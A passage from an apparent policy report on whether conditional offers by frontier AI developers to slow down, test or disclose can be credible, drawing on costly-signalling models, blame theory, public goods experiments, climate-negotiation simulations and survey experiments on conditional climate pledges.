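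Many actions combine the two mechanisms. The political scientist Slantchev argues that military moves both cost money and make it harder to back down. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two kinds of cost. "Installment costs" are payments that continue into the future, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. "Reducible costs" are upfront payments that the signaller can recoup by following through. Packing a suitcase before threatening to move out takes time, but the person would have to pack anyway if they left. A developer that prepares secure offices for evaluators pays a reducible cost, because it would need the offices once the arrangement began.

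Quek tested all four with 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over territory and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. Each participant read that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For three of the four mechanisms, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 made it much more believable. Reducible costs made it more believable at both levels. The scenario was abstract and concerned threats, so it is only indirect evidence about companies' promises, but it suggests that a small cost may not make a promise more believable.

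There is also doubt about how often audiences punish broken commitments. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs mattered much in any of them. Carson (2011), in *Blame Dynamics and Audience Cost Theory*, points out that an audience punishes a leader only if it both dislikes the broken commitment and holds the leader responsible. A developer that abandons a promise will probably say that a rival cheated first, or that the promise never covered the case in question. The easier such an excuse is to believe, the less the audience will punish the developer.

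### When bluffing pays

A short calculation shows when an insincere developer gains by making an offer. Let r be the credit it earns for offering, and p the chance that the condition will later hold. If the condition does hold, the developer can comply, which costs it L, or break its promise, which costs it k in penalties and lost reputation. It will choose whichever is cheaper. Its expected cost is therefore p times the smaller of L and k, and it gains by bluffing when

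p × min(L, k) < r.

Suppose that complying would cost an insincere developer 10, breaking the promise would cost it more than 10, and making the offer earns credit worth 1. Bluffing is then worthwhile whenever p, the probability that the condition is met, is below 0.1. A sincere developer also makes the offer, because it earns the same credit and would be glad to see the condition met, so observers learn nothing from the offer. When p is above 0.1, only the sincere developer makes the offer, and observers can take it as proof of sincerity. These numbers are illustrative.

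A small penalty for breaking the promise has the same effect as an unlikely condition. With L still at 10 and r at 1, lowering the penalty widens the range in which bluffing is worthwhile.

| Cost of breaking the promise (k) | Bluffing pays when p is |
| --- | --- |
| 10 or more | below 0.1 |
| 5 | below 0.2 |
| 2 | below 0.5 |
| less than 1 | anything |

Raising the penalty k above 10 has no further effect, because the developer would then comply and lose 10. If p is 0.01, the expected loss is at most 0.1, however large the penalty, so penalties cannot make an offer informative if its condition will almost certainly never hold.

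An offer can also be uninformative because it requires very little. If complying would lower an insincere developer's payoff by only 0.5, the developer gains by making the offer, whatever the value of p, and it would also keep its promise. The arrangement therefore works even though observers learn nothing about the developer's intentions.

So far, the credit for making an offer has been fixed. Suppose instead that half of all developers are sincere, and that credit equals the probability observers assign to a developer being sincere. Silence earns no credit, because a sincere developer would have made the offer. With L at 10 and p at 0.08, the expected loss from bluffing is 0.8. If all the insincere developers bluffed, an offer would earn only 0.5, so some of them would stop. If none bluffed, an offer would earn 1, so some would start. In equilibrium, a quarter of them bluff, and observers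 correctly believe that a developer that makes the offer has an 80% chance of being sincere. All the insincere developers bluff only when p is 0.05 or lower. Offers can therefore be informative when observers allow for bluffing, even where they would be uninformative if observers took them at face value.

Sunk costs can deter a bluffer directly. With the earlier fixed credit of 1 and a p of 0.05, an insincere developer expects to lose 0.5 by bluffing, which leaves a net gain of 0.5. Requiring an upfront payment of more than 0.5 to make the offer would therefore make bluffing unprofitable. A sincere developer that would gain 10 if the condition held would pay up to 1.5, so any payment between 0.5 and 1.5 separates the two. At a p of 0.01, the payment has to fall between 0.9 and 1.1. At a p of zero, no payment separates them, because the condition cannot hold and both kinds of developer will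 pay the same amount for the credit alone.

### How the condition affects the chance of a bluff

The developer that writes the offer can also lower p by requiring many others to join. If each rival independently has an even chance of accepting, p is 0.5 for an offer that needs one acceptance. It falls to about 0.06 for an offer that needs four, as when all five of the leading developers named earlier must join. In the example with a fixed credit, that is low enough that a developer can gain by bluffing. Yet requiring everyone to join also best protects a sincere developer from slowing down while a rival races, so the safest offer to make may not be the most revealing.

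A developer has less reason to bluff if it expects the others to bluff too. If the offer takes effect once all five developers publish the same text, and all five publish it as a bluff, each must either slow down or openly break its word. Bluffing is safer if the condition also requires something that no developer can supply, such as a foreign government's consent or a verification technology that nobody has built. Anthropic's June 2026 pledge depended partly on such technology. That makes the pledge weaker evidence of sincerity, but it is not evidence of a bluff, since a sincere company would want verification too.

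This is one reason specific terms matter. If Ash promises to slow down once "adequate verification" exists, outsiders cannot estimate p, and Ash can always say that the verification is inadequate. If Ash names an auditor, the records the auditor must see and a date, outsiders can judge how likely the condition is to hold. They can also tell later whether Ash has broken its promise, which raises k by removing the excuses that matter in Carson's argument.

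### What observers can infer from a refusal

When Birch turns down Ash's offer, observers deciding whether to blame it want to know whether it is unwilling to slow down on any reasonable terms. Suppose they initially think Birch is equally likely to be willing or unwilling. Suppose a willing developer would accept these terms 90% of the time, while an unwilling one would accept them 10% of the time, perhaps because it intends to cheat.

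If there were 200 developers in Birch's position, half of them would be willing. Ten of the willing developers would refuse, and so would 90 of the unwilling ones. Only ten of the 100 that refused would be willing, so a refusal should lower the observers' belief that Birch is willing from 50% to 10%.

Now suppose Ash adds a clause that gives its own engineers access to every member's unreleased models. Most willing developers object to the clause, so only 20% of them now accept. Unwilling developers still accept 10% of the time. Eighty willing developers and 90 unwilling ones therefore refuse, and the chance that a refusing developer is willing is now 80 in 170, or about 47%.

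| Terms | Willing developers that refuse (of 100) | Unwilling developers that refuse (of 100) | Belief in willingness after a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the clause | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| With the clause | 80 | 90 | 47% |

These figures are also illustrative. The inference depends on how differently willing and unwilling parties respond, so it is fair to blame a party for refusing terms only if those terms would be acceptable to a willing party.

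A refusal can be weak evidence of unwillingness even when the clause is reasonable. A willing developer may also hold back because it expects the others to, as in the testing game. If such doubts, or legal advice, cut the acceptance rate of willing developers from 90% to 50%, observers who see Birch refuse should put the chance that it is willing at about 36%. Their starting belief matters too. Observers who were 90% sure that Birch was willing should still be 50% sure after it refuses the terms without the clause. Birch's admirers and critics can therefore both reason correctly from the same refusal and still disagree about Birch's motives.

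All these observers have read and understood the terms. A public that has heard only that Ash made an offer and Birch refused may assume the terms were fair and lower its belief to 10%, when 47% is correct. An insincere Ash gains from the clause in two ways. A refusal becomes more likely, which makes bluffing safer, and Birch gets the blame. Arms-control negotiators have been accused of seeking this kind of advantage by making offers designed to be refused.

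Groseclose and McCarty (2000) model bargaining of this kind in *The Politics of Blame*. The US Congress sends the president a bill, and the president signs or vetoes it while voters watch. Both sides care what voters will conclude, and this affects which bills Congress writes and whether the president vetoes them. In the published version, *The politics of blame* (2001), poorly informed voters can leave Congress and the president with an outcome that both could have improved on, even though each is fully informed about the other. The model predicts that the president's approval rating falls after a veto.

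If Birch is willing to participate, a good response is to publish Ash's terms without the disputed clause and offer to sign them. Ash must then accept or explain why the clause was essential. Birch's counter-offer could itself be a bluff, but a risky one, because Ash has already agreed to the other terms and may well accept.

### Letting someone else impose the limits

A party can also reveal its aims by giving up control. Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs*, asks why powerful states take their military plans to international organisations when they could act alone. He argues that a state with limited aims can tolerate the restrictions such a body imposes, while a state with aggressive aims would be unwilling to accept them. Other governments can therefore treat a state's acceptance of the restrictions as evidence that its aims are limited.

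Thompson lists four overlapping burdens. The state loses freedom of action, because it has to propose aims that others will support. It must also negotiate an agreement, accept delay, and face closer scrutiny afterwards from members that do not share its interests. A coalition of like-minded allies imposes few limits, so outsiders learn little from its approval. The United Nations Security Council has members with diverse interests, and five of them can veto a resolution. Its approval is therefore more informative, both to governments that worry about the state's intentions and to foreign publics that have little time to study the policy itself.

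Thompson's main case is the Gulf War. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States obtained twelve Security Council resolutions before it used force, and almost forty countries contributed personnel to the coalition. President George H. W. Bush and his advisers confirmed that they had wanted the Council's support for political rather than military reasons. This fits Thompson's argument, but Iraq had seized all of Kuwait, and many governments might have supported a war without the Council's approval. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after failing to get the Council's approval. Thompson uses this episode to distinguish signalling from commitment. Accepting an international body's constraints may reveal a state's present aims, but it does not force a powerful state to accept them next time.

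This argument suggests that the parts of a conditional offer that deserve most attention are who decides whether Ash's rivals have complied and, if an independent body decides, who sits on it. If Ash itself decides, it can keep p low by never being satisfied. If Ash lets an independent body decide, it loses that way out, which an insincere Ash has much more reason to fear than a sincere one. A panel of developers that all prefer light rules is like a coalition of allies, and its approval would reassure few outsiders. The panel would have to include members with different interests, perhaps rivals, regulators and independent researchers. A sincere company might still refuse to hand over the decision because it fears leaks or incompetence, so refusing is weaker evidence of bad intentions than accepting is of good ones.

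### Disclosure that depends on disclosure

Sometimes a developer is offering information, such as its test results or incident records. Economists have a well-known argument that conditions are unnecessary in such cases. If companies can prove how well their models performed, the company with the best results will publish them. The second best will then publish too, so that nobody confuses it with the worst, and so on. This process is called unravelling. Where it works, observers take silence to mean the worst possible result, so refusing to disclose is as damaging as disclosing bad news.

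Unravelling can stop when disclosure is expensive, or when observers are unsure whether a company can prove its claims. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) examines another obstacle, in which the inspection that would prove a helpful fact also exposes a harmful one. In its example, one country offers another a division of disputed territory without knowing whether the other's army is strong. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, which a strong country rejects, and they fight. The strong country could avoid the war by letting inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it will not guess, but it will attack once it knows the location. The strong country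 therefore keeps the inspectors out and fights a war that both sides would rather have avoided.

Conditional disclosure solves the problem if the promises are binding. The strong country admits inspectors only if the other has bound itself to accept an agreed division and not to exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a version of the commitment folk theorem for such promises. In their version, each player must get at least what it could expect if the others punished it and kept their own information from it. Withholding the information is essential to the result, because players who disclosed unconditionally could be exploited by the player they were trying to punish.

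A developer could face a similar difficulty. Evaluators who confirm that its safeguards work may also learn how to bypass them, or how the company trained the model. If so, the company's silence is only weak evidence that its safeguards are poor, and an offer to open its records if rivals open theirs could lead to disclosures that no company would make alone.

The model requires much more than companies can deliver today. Its players read one another's commitments before acting, and in one version they are computer programs that inspect each other's code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton themselves say that no current institution or AI system has the necessary transparency and ability to bind itself. They add that reading a program's code might expose the information the program was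 meant to protect, and suggest that copies of the programs could inspect each other inside a sealed system that erases its contents if a copy tries to leak anything.

With a trusted auditor, companies could use a simpler arrangement than the model's, which was designed to work without one. The auditor could collect test results from every developer and release them only when all had arrived, so no company would have to disclose first. But the auditor could not stop a rival from exploiting the released results, so the companies would still need a penalty for misuse or a way to publish less.

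### Whether specific terms help a spoiler

When an offer's terms are specific, a rival can also see exactly which condition to leave unmet. Suppose Ash's offer takes effect when Birch and Cedar have signed and each has given a named auditor access to its training records. Cedar wants to keep racing but does not want the blame for refusing. It signs publicly, then spends a year arguing about the auditor's confidentiality agreement. The offer never takes effect, and Cedar can say throughout that it supports the arrangement.

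Vague terms would not prevent this. If Ash had asked only for "meaningful cooperation", Cedar could claim to be cooperating already, and nobody could prove otherwise. Specific terms at least let observers see which condition failed and who was responsible. A deadline also helps. If a willing developer grants access within three months 90% of the time and an unwilling one only 10% of the time, missing the deadline is as strong evidence of unwillingness as refusing the original offer.

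The reply holds only if Cedar can meet the condition by itself. If the auditor is slow, or Ash also has to approve the confidentiality agreement, willing developers will often miss the deadline too, and Cedar can plausibly blame someone else. Ash should therefore give each member duties that it can perform alone and let a neutral party decide whether it has done so. Even then, a rival that does not care about its reputation can block the arrangement without losing anything. Ash's best protection is a threshold that the others can reach without that rival, even though this gives members a reason to free ride.

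Publishing everything can also weaken Ash's bargaining position. Farrell and Rabin describe a game in which Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing and earns more if the firm hires her before she tells it. She has a good reason to keep quiet whichever task it is, so the firm should not infer anything about the task from her silence. Ash has a similar reason to keep quiet about the smallest group it would join, since Cedar will stay out if it knows that Ash would accept a group of two. Ash can publish complete terms for the arrangement it wants without revealing what it would do if that arrangement failed, and observers should not take this silence as a sign of bad faith.

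## Laboratory experiments and simulations: do conditional promises raise cooperation?

Players in formal models work out the best reply to every offer, but real people may miss a good offer, turn down one that seems unfair, or cooperate against their own interest. Most experiments on conditional promises use the public goods game. Each player receives some money and chooses how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares among all the players, including those who gave nothing. A player always earns the most by keeping the money, but all the players earn more if everyone contributes than if nobody does.

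*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) adapts a well-known public goods game by Fehr and Gächter. Four players each receive 20 credits and choose how many to put into a shared pot, and every credit in the pot pays 0.4 credits to each player. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20 credits. If everybody contributes everything, each gets 32, but a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 44. When Fehr and Gächter ran the game with people, contributions declined over time unless the players could punish one another.

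Contributions come partly from conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, cite an estimate that about half of people do this to some degree. A conditional promise should suit them, because it commits them to what they already want to do.

### A leader's promise

Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, studied groups of one leader and three followers. The leader made a conditional promise about its own contribution, and the followers could respond as they liked. The promise could raise the followers' contributions and the group's total if it was credible and if carrying it out substantially affected the followers' earnings. But each factor had a significant effect only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts.

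Self-interest can explain why credibility and size mattered. A follower has little reason to respond to a promise that the leader will probably break, or to one that is worth almost nothing when kept. Self-interest less easily explains why the leader's own gains mattered, because a follower who profits from a deal should not mind how much the leader earns. The followers may have cared about fairness. If so, the formal models leave out a weakness in an offer from the company that is ahead in AI development. When every company slows down equally, that company keeps its lead, and the others may refuse because they think it gains the most, even if they would gain too.

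A leader can also influence others by contributing first, without setting any condition. *Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) combined the results of experiments in which group members saw a leader's contribution before choosing their own. Contributions were persistently higher, and closer to one another, than when everybody chose at the same time. A conditional offer therefore has to do better than going first. Going first is the more convincing signal because the leader has already contributed, but it leaves the leader at risk of contributing when others do not, and a conditional offer is meant to remove that risk.

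Hovi's conference abstract *Leading by Example Versus Leading by Conditional Commitment* describes the design of an experiment comparing the two kinds of leadership but reports no results. Groups of four play for 16 rounds and risk losing their savings if their total contributions fall below half of the maximum. In one version, the leader contributes first. In another, the leader commits to one contribution if the followers give at least half of their money on average, and to a different one if they do not. A further version uses the smallest contribution by any follower instead of the average, so a single holdout can prevent the condition from being met. For example, followers who give everything, half and nothing meet the average condition but not the condition on the smallest contribution.

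### Giving everyone the option

Casari and Tavoni let every player say "I will if you will". They recruited 315 students in Bologna, divided them equally among five versions of a game, and put them in fixed groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, a student received 12 points and either kept or contributed all of them. Each group had a small, a medium and a large member, to represent countries of different sizes. A contribution from the small member gave everybody in the group 4 points, one from the medium member gave 6, and one from the large member gave 8.

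In the basic version, students could only contribute or keep their points. In the I-Will-If-You-Will version, they could also offer to contribute if at least one other member did, and a computer carried out the promise. Two further versions, one with the conditional option and one without, let contributors pay to fine those who had kept their points, and let the targets retaliate. In the club version, anyone who made a conditional promise also had to fine those who did not contribute.

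| Version | Share of choices that ended in a contribution | Earnings per round after fines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribute or keep | 43.5% | 14.8 |
| With the conditional option | 40.8% | 14.5 |
| With fines | 50.5% | 13.6 |
| With the conditional option and fines | 51.6% | 13.9 |
| Club | 56.5% | 13.7 |

The conditional option did not raise cooperation. The drop from 43.5% to 40.8% could easily be due to chance. Students with the option were willing to contribute in 49.8% of cases, but many of their conditional offers went unmatched.

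The option protected people from contributing alone, but those it protected mostly stopped contributing, and the share of rounds in which nobody contributed rose from 30% to 43%. Casari and Tavoni estimate that more than four in five of the students who made conditional offers would otherwise have contributed unconditionally, and that the rest were former free riders who needed reassurance. Similarly, inviting an AI developer to make its testing conditional could lead it to do less if it would otherwise have tested its models thoroughly.

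The result is only limited evidence against conditional offers in general, because the students could make only a weak one. They could require one other contributor, but that did not guarantee against a loss. If only the small and medium members contributed, each received 10 points for the 12 it had given up. The small and large members would break even as a pair, and only the medium and large members would gain. A student could not choose a partner or make the offer depend on all three contributing, even though each would have received 18 points if all three did. A member who stayed out while the other two contributed got between 22 and 26 points. The option was therefore like Ash's offer to join if at least two developers do, and it created the same temptation to be the one who stays out.

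In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), each player chooses the number by sending a message of the form "I will contribute if at least k people contribute in total". A player can send what the paper calls an unexploitable message by setting k high enough that contributing never leaves it worse off. The small member in Casari and Tavoni's game could have done this by asking for three contributors. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if players use only unexploitable messages and keep switching to ones that serve them better, they can settle only on an efficient outcome, in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

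An efficient outcome need not include everyone. In the testing game, for example, the regime with only Ash and Birch is efficient. The theorem, which Reischmann and Oechssler set out to test in the laboratory, also applies to players who can revise their offers repeatedly. Developers that rewrite their safety policies once or twice a year would have few chances to discover which terms match.

Casari and Tavoni's club achieved the most cooperation, but the increase over the basic game was only marginally significant, and the students earned less because the fines and the cost of imposing them outweighed the benefit of the extra contributions. Small members did worst, earning 12.8 points a round against 14.7 for large members. A punisher gave up 1 point to take 8 from a small member, but only 2 from a large one. About 60% of those who kept their points in the club version chose to retaliate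 against anyone who fined them. Casari and Tavoni describe their design as a stress test for climate clubs, since the original proposal did not include retaliation or make sanctions costly to impose. A powerful outsider could realistically retaliate if an alliance of AI developers or governments tried to penalise it.

### One minimum for everybody

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, got much better results by changing what players negotiated. Their 500 participants in Munich played in groups of four, with new partners in each of five rounds. In the main experiment, the players had different amounts to invest and benefited differently from a common project. They first chose whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined exchanged proposals for three minutes, and everybody then decided how much to invest.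 Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three kinds of negotiation:

- With individual pledges, each player decided only its own contribution.
- With a tailored agreement, players proposed a separate amount for each person, and the deal took effect only if every participant accepted the same list.
- With a uniform minimum, each participant proposed one amount for all of them, and the lowest proposal applied to everyone in the negotiation.

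The uniform minimum makes each player's commitment conditional on the others' commitments. Nobody has to invest more than they proposed, and a player who proposes more has to invest more only if the others also agree to. The players who benefited least got back 0.4 for every unit that anybody invested. One of them would lose 0.6 by investing an extra unit alone, but would gain 0.6 if all four players invested an extra unit. With three players the gain would be 0.2, and with only two, each such player would lose 0.2. A self-interested player should therefore propose a high minimum, provided that at least three players have joined.

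Schmidt and Ockenfels ran these negotiations both with enforcement, where the computer prevented players from investing less than they had agreed, and without it, where players could ignore the agreement without penalty. The table gives averages for all players, including those who stayed out, as percentages of the amount that would have been best for the group.

| What players negotiated | Promised, with enforcement | Invested, with enforcement | Promised, without enforcement | Invested, without enforcement |
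| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual pledges | 40 | 45 | 65 | 34 |
| Tailored agreement | 33 | 48 | 25 | 34 |
| Uniform minimum | 73 | 83 | 78 | 52 |

With enforcement, the uniform minimum brought investment to 83% of the best level, nearly twice as much as either alternative. Although players could benefit from the agreement without being part of it, 82% joined the negotiation.

Tailored agreements did badly mainly because players often could not agree on one. Each player wanted a list that required more from the others, and only 43% of negotiations succeeded, although those that did committed participants to 87% of the best level on average. When Schmidt and Ockenfels repeated the experiment with four identical players, equal contributions were the obvious solution, and the tailored agreement did about as well as the uniform minimum (58% and 57%).

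Frontier developers differ in size, technical progress and business model, so they resemble the unequal players. The experiment suggests that they would agree more easily on a single rule, such as a minimum number of weeks of outside testing for every new model, than on a separate quota for each company. Schmidt and Ockenfels found that earlier experiments on minimum contributions mostly support their result, although in some circumstances a minimum may lead otherwise generous people to give less.

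A weakness of the rule is that a participant that proposes almost nothing binds everyone else to the same. If one of five developers proposed a single day of testing, it would do more damage than if it had stayed away and let the other four agree on six weeks. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge that some countries will always be unwilling, and suggest beginning with a smaller group of major powers. For developers, this means deciding whom to invite before choosing the rule.

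### What happens without enforcement

Removing enforcement lowered investment under the uniform minimum from 83% to 52%, a drop of more than a third. Investment fell by about a quarter under individual pledges and by 30% under tailored agreements, both of which started from lower levels. Even without enforcement, the uniform minimum produced more investment than either alternative with enforcement. Enforcement alone therefore does not produce cooperation if the agreement requires little or the parties never reach one.

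The results for individual pledges are especially relevant to companies that announce their own commitments. When nobody could enforce the pledges, players promised more than before (65% instead of 40%) but delivered less (34% instead of 45%). Anyone judging the two groups by their pledges would have been wrong about which was more cooperative.

Still, 34% is well above the zero that standard theory predicts for selfish players, and other experiments help to explain why some people keep promises that nobody enforces. Casal, Mittone and Ploner had groups of five play a game in which they moved in turn and created a surplus only if they kept cooperating. Cooperation rose substantially when every player had to state an intention, even though breaking the promise carried no penalty. When promises were optional, fewer people made one, and cooperation did not rise significantly. Company pledges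 are normally optional, so a regulator might get more cooperation by requiring each developer to say publicly whether it would accept a given set of terms, even if the statements were non-binding. Nobody has tested this on companies.

In the laboratory experiment in *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, excuses also weakened promises. Most people kept their word when they could not have denied responsibility for breaking it, but a significant number broke it when they had a plausible excuse. Those with an excuse still cooperated more than people who had not communicated at all. This supports the argument, made earlier from Carson's work on blame, that precise terms make a promise harder to abandon. It also suggests that vague conditions are a danger in conditional promises, because they give people the excuse that "the others did not really comply."

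The experiments also differed in who was bound by a promise. In Casari and Tavoni's experiment, a computer carried out every conditional promise, so broken promises cannot explain the poor result for the conditional option. In their treatments with enforcement, Schmidt and Ockenfels bound only those who had signed. In the experiment by Helland and colleagues, followers were free throughout, so a promise could work only by changing what followers expected the leader to do. An offer published by a single developer is closest to this last case, at least until another company accepts it.

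### Who sets up the enforcement

In most of these experiments, the experimenter supplied the enforcement. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl tested whether players would create it themselves. In theory, self-interested players may set up an institution that punishes members who fail to contribute, even if it covers only part of the group. Players in the experiment did not always manage to form an institution, but the institutions they formed raised cooperation and the group's earnings.

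In one important departure from the theory, players were unwilling to put an institution into effect if it let some of the group free ride, as Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) reported in the working paper. In theory, Cedar should not believe Ash's threat to stay out unless all three developers join. The threat is more believable if people often give up a profitable smaller deal when an outsider would benefit from it, as the experiment suggests they do. But this behavior also means that cooperation can fail completely when most of the group wants it. A company's board may be less willing than a student to sacrifice earnings for this reason, which would weaken both effects.

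Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that institutions almost never formed when they increased the group from four people to eight or twelve. An agreement among the five developers named earlier would be close in size to the groups of four. Adding the leading Chinese companies would bring it closer to the larger groups, but an agreement without them might not make development any safer.

### Trained agents in a climate simulation

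Simulations let researchers test more complicated agreements than people could learn in an hour. RICE-N is a computer model of the climate and the world economy in which software agents, each representing a region, negotiate and trade. The 2022 paper *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* introduced RICE-N and announced a competition to design rules for the negotiations. One of the competition's three tracks scored the rules on their climate and economic results, and an expert jury was to help judge what might work in practice.

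Heitzig and colleagues entered a competition with the mechanism that selects the largest set of actions consistent with everyone's conditional offers. Each region could make several offers in every five-year period, for example to cut emissions by 20% if the worldwide cut reached 30%, and by 40% if it reached 40%. The agents learned by trial and error which offers served them best. Heitzig and colleagues described the results as "promising but mixed and somewhat inconclusive". They submitted the results to the track that scored performance, but declined to use them as evidence when they argued for the mechanism in another track.

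They found a likely reason in a much simpler test with two identical regions. Without negotiation, each region would cut its emissions by 30%, for a combined payoff of 1.442. The highest combined payoff, 1.496, required each to cut by 60%, and both could secure it by offering to cut 60% on condition that the average cut was also 60%. The trained agents reached only about 1.47, roughly half of the possible gain. In Heitzig's earlier work, players who followed a simple rule for improving their offers quickly found the best outcome.

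The problem seems to come from how the agents learned. A generous offer earns nothing until the other side has learned to accept it, and by then the first agent may have dropped it. Each agent also treated the others as if their behaviour were fixed, although they were all changing at once. While experimenting, agents sometimes ended up cutting more than was worthwhile. They then struggled to reverse this, because an agent that withdrew its excessive offer could be left with no agreement unless it had already made a smaller one. Heitzig and colleagues found that letting agents rank their offers helped somewhat in small groups, but rewarding them early in training for the group's success made no significant difference.

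The agents' failure is weak evidence about governments or companies, which can read a proposal and see that both sides would gain. Success would have been more informative, but it would have shown only that agents with particular aims could find a good agreement by themselves, assuming everyone kept it. Heitzig and colleagues point out that their simulated regions have no lobby groups or parliamentary factions that might block an agreement at home, and that the agents cannot discuss their offers in ordinary language. They suggest adding a mediator that proposes terms and checks what the parties report.

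Researchers choose the aims of simulated agents. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, agents told to maximise their earnings in a public goods game contributed almost nothing. Such simulations can reveal flaws in an agreement's rules before anyone signs it, but they cannot show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is a conditional cooperator.

### From students to companies

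Secrecy is the greatest difference between these experiments and AI development. The students in Casari and Tavoni's experiment saw who had contributed after every round. Schmidt and Ockenfels showed all the negotiators what each proposal would earn them. An AI developer can hide a training run, and its rivals don't know how much a month's delay would cost it, so they may not be able to tell whether a company that rejects a uniform rule is unwilling to cooperate or faces unusually high costs. Secrecy also makes cheating more tempting, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Experiments with visible contributions therefore probably overstate how well an unmonitored agreement would work.

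The cooperation that survived without enforcement also depended on people who kept their word even though it cost them a few euros of their own money. A chief executive who keeps a costly promise spends shareholders' money and may lose the job for it, and the successor may not feel bound by the promise.

Schmidt and Ockenfels matched their players with new, anonymous partners in every round, so nobody could build a reputation. In contrast, the same few AI developers deal with one another for years, and each has reason to worry about how rivals and regulators will treat it next time. But repeated interaction doesn't guarantee cooperation. Casari and Tavoni kept their groups together for 30 rounds, and contributions still declined.

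The basic public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma. If developers are in one too, the experiments suggest that they will need a common rule and some way to enforce it, and that inviting them to make conditional offers may achieve little by itself. But if developers are in an assurance game, their problem is easier than the one in the experiments, and reassurance could work better on companies than it did on students in Bologna.

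## Survey experiments: does the public reward conditional offers and blame those who refuse?

Supporters of conditional offers expect onlookers, especially voters, to think well of whoever makes the offer and badly of whoever refuses it. Political scientists test claims like this with survey experiments, in which they describe a situation to many people, vary a detail at random, and compare the answers.

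In climate policy, more than 120 countries have attached conditions to their targets under the Paris Agreement. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, pledged to cut its emissions to 21% below their expected level, but 19 of the 21 percentage points are conditional. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) asked whether such pledges win public support, abroad or at home. They surveyed at least 1,000 people online in each of ten countries with high emissions: the United States, Mexico, Brazil, the United Kingdom, Germany, South Africa, India, China, Japan and Indonesia. The surveys ran in October 2021, in the week before the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow.

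### Another country's offer

Respondents read that, according to scientists, countries need to cut emissions by 30% on average by 2030 "to keep the planet safe for humans". They then used a slider to show what cut their own country should promise. After some unrelated questions, they learned of a pledge by another country and answered again. Aklin and colleagues set the size of that pledge relative to each person's first answer. Someone who had first chosen 40% would see one of these five pledges:

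| The other country's pledge | Cut the respondent then wanted at home, compared with the 40% pledge |
| --- | --- |
| 30%, whatever others do | smaller |
| 30%, plus 10% if others agree to the same | smaller |
| 40%, whatever others do | – |
| 40%, plus 10% if others agree to the same | no larger |
| 50%, whatever others do | slightly larger |

The fourth pledge is the kind of offer that supporters have in mind, in which another country would go further than respondents had wanted their own to go, if others did too. It did not make respondents want more from their own government. Only the unconditional 50% pledge did, and the effect was small. Pledges from countries that respondents considered similar to their own did not have consistently different effects from other pledges. These results cover nine countries and exclude Germany, where a programming error spoiled the data.

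People apparently gave little credit for the conditional part of a pledge. That is reasonable if they doubted the condition would be met, but some may have misunderstood the pledge. Aklin and colleagues asked respondents how much a country would cut if it had promised 20%, plus another 10% if others acted, and the others did nothing. Only 68% chose 20% over the other option, 30%. If everyone who did not understand the question guessed at random, only about 36% understood it. The main results were the same among those who answered correctly, so confusion does not explain them. But the number of people who struggled with a one-sentence promise is relevant to any company that expects the public to blame a rival for refusing its terms.

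Respondents used the slider to show what they wanted their country to promise, and could not answer "40% alone, but 50% if others do the same". Someone with that view might leave the slider at 40% after reading the fourth pledge, even if she wanted her government to accept the offer. The pledge also did not specify how many other countries had to agree, so respondents had no reason to think that the outcome depended on their own country. The result is therefore good evidence that a conditional offer does not by itself make people abroad more ambitious, but weak evidence about whether they would support accepting one.

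Aklin and colleagues also did not ask anyone to judge a government that had refused an offer, so their results bear on blame only indirectly. If an offer doesn't sway a foreign public, its government probably has less to fear from refusing.

### Offers that ask for help

Many poorer countries make part of their pledge conditional on money or technology from richer ones. To test whether this attracts support, Aklin and colleagues used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of the options at once. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary developing countries and chose which should have priority for aid. The countries differed in how much they would cut without help (from nothing to 50%), whether they would cut another 10% with help, how rich they were, and who would monitor them.

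Comparing pledges with the same total isolates the effect of the condition. Suppose country A will cut 10% whatever happens, and country B will cut 10% only if it receives aid. Both countries cut 10% if the aid goes to B, but only A does if the aid goes to A. A donor interested only in emissions should choose B, assuming that the countries are the same size and keep their word, but respondents tended to prefer A. Making part of a pledge conditional increased support for aid only when the country also promised large unconditional cuts, which few developing countries do.

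Respondents may have distrusted B, or they may have wanted to reward effort. Aklin and colleagues note that a conditional pledge can suggest that a government is not serious, and that a government paid to make progress has a reason to make it slowly. An AI developer that asked for technical help in return for joining a testing regime could face the same suspicion, unless it already did a good deal of testing on its own.

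### The audience at home

In another conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pledges that their own country might make. Making the last 10% of a pledge depend on other countries reduced support when the total cut was low, but raised it by around 5 percentage points when the total was high. The effect changed direction at around 30%, which respondents had read was the necessary cut. They seem to have wanted their country to do its share regardless and to make only the extra effort depend on others. The pattern was similar in Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, whose governments have made conditional pledges.

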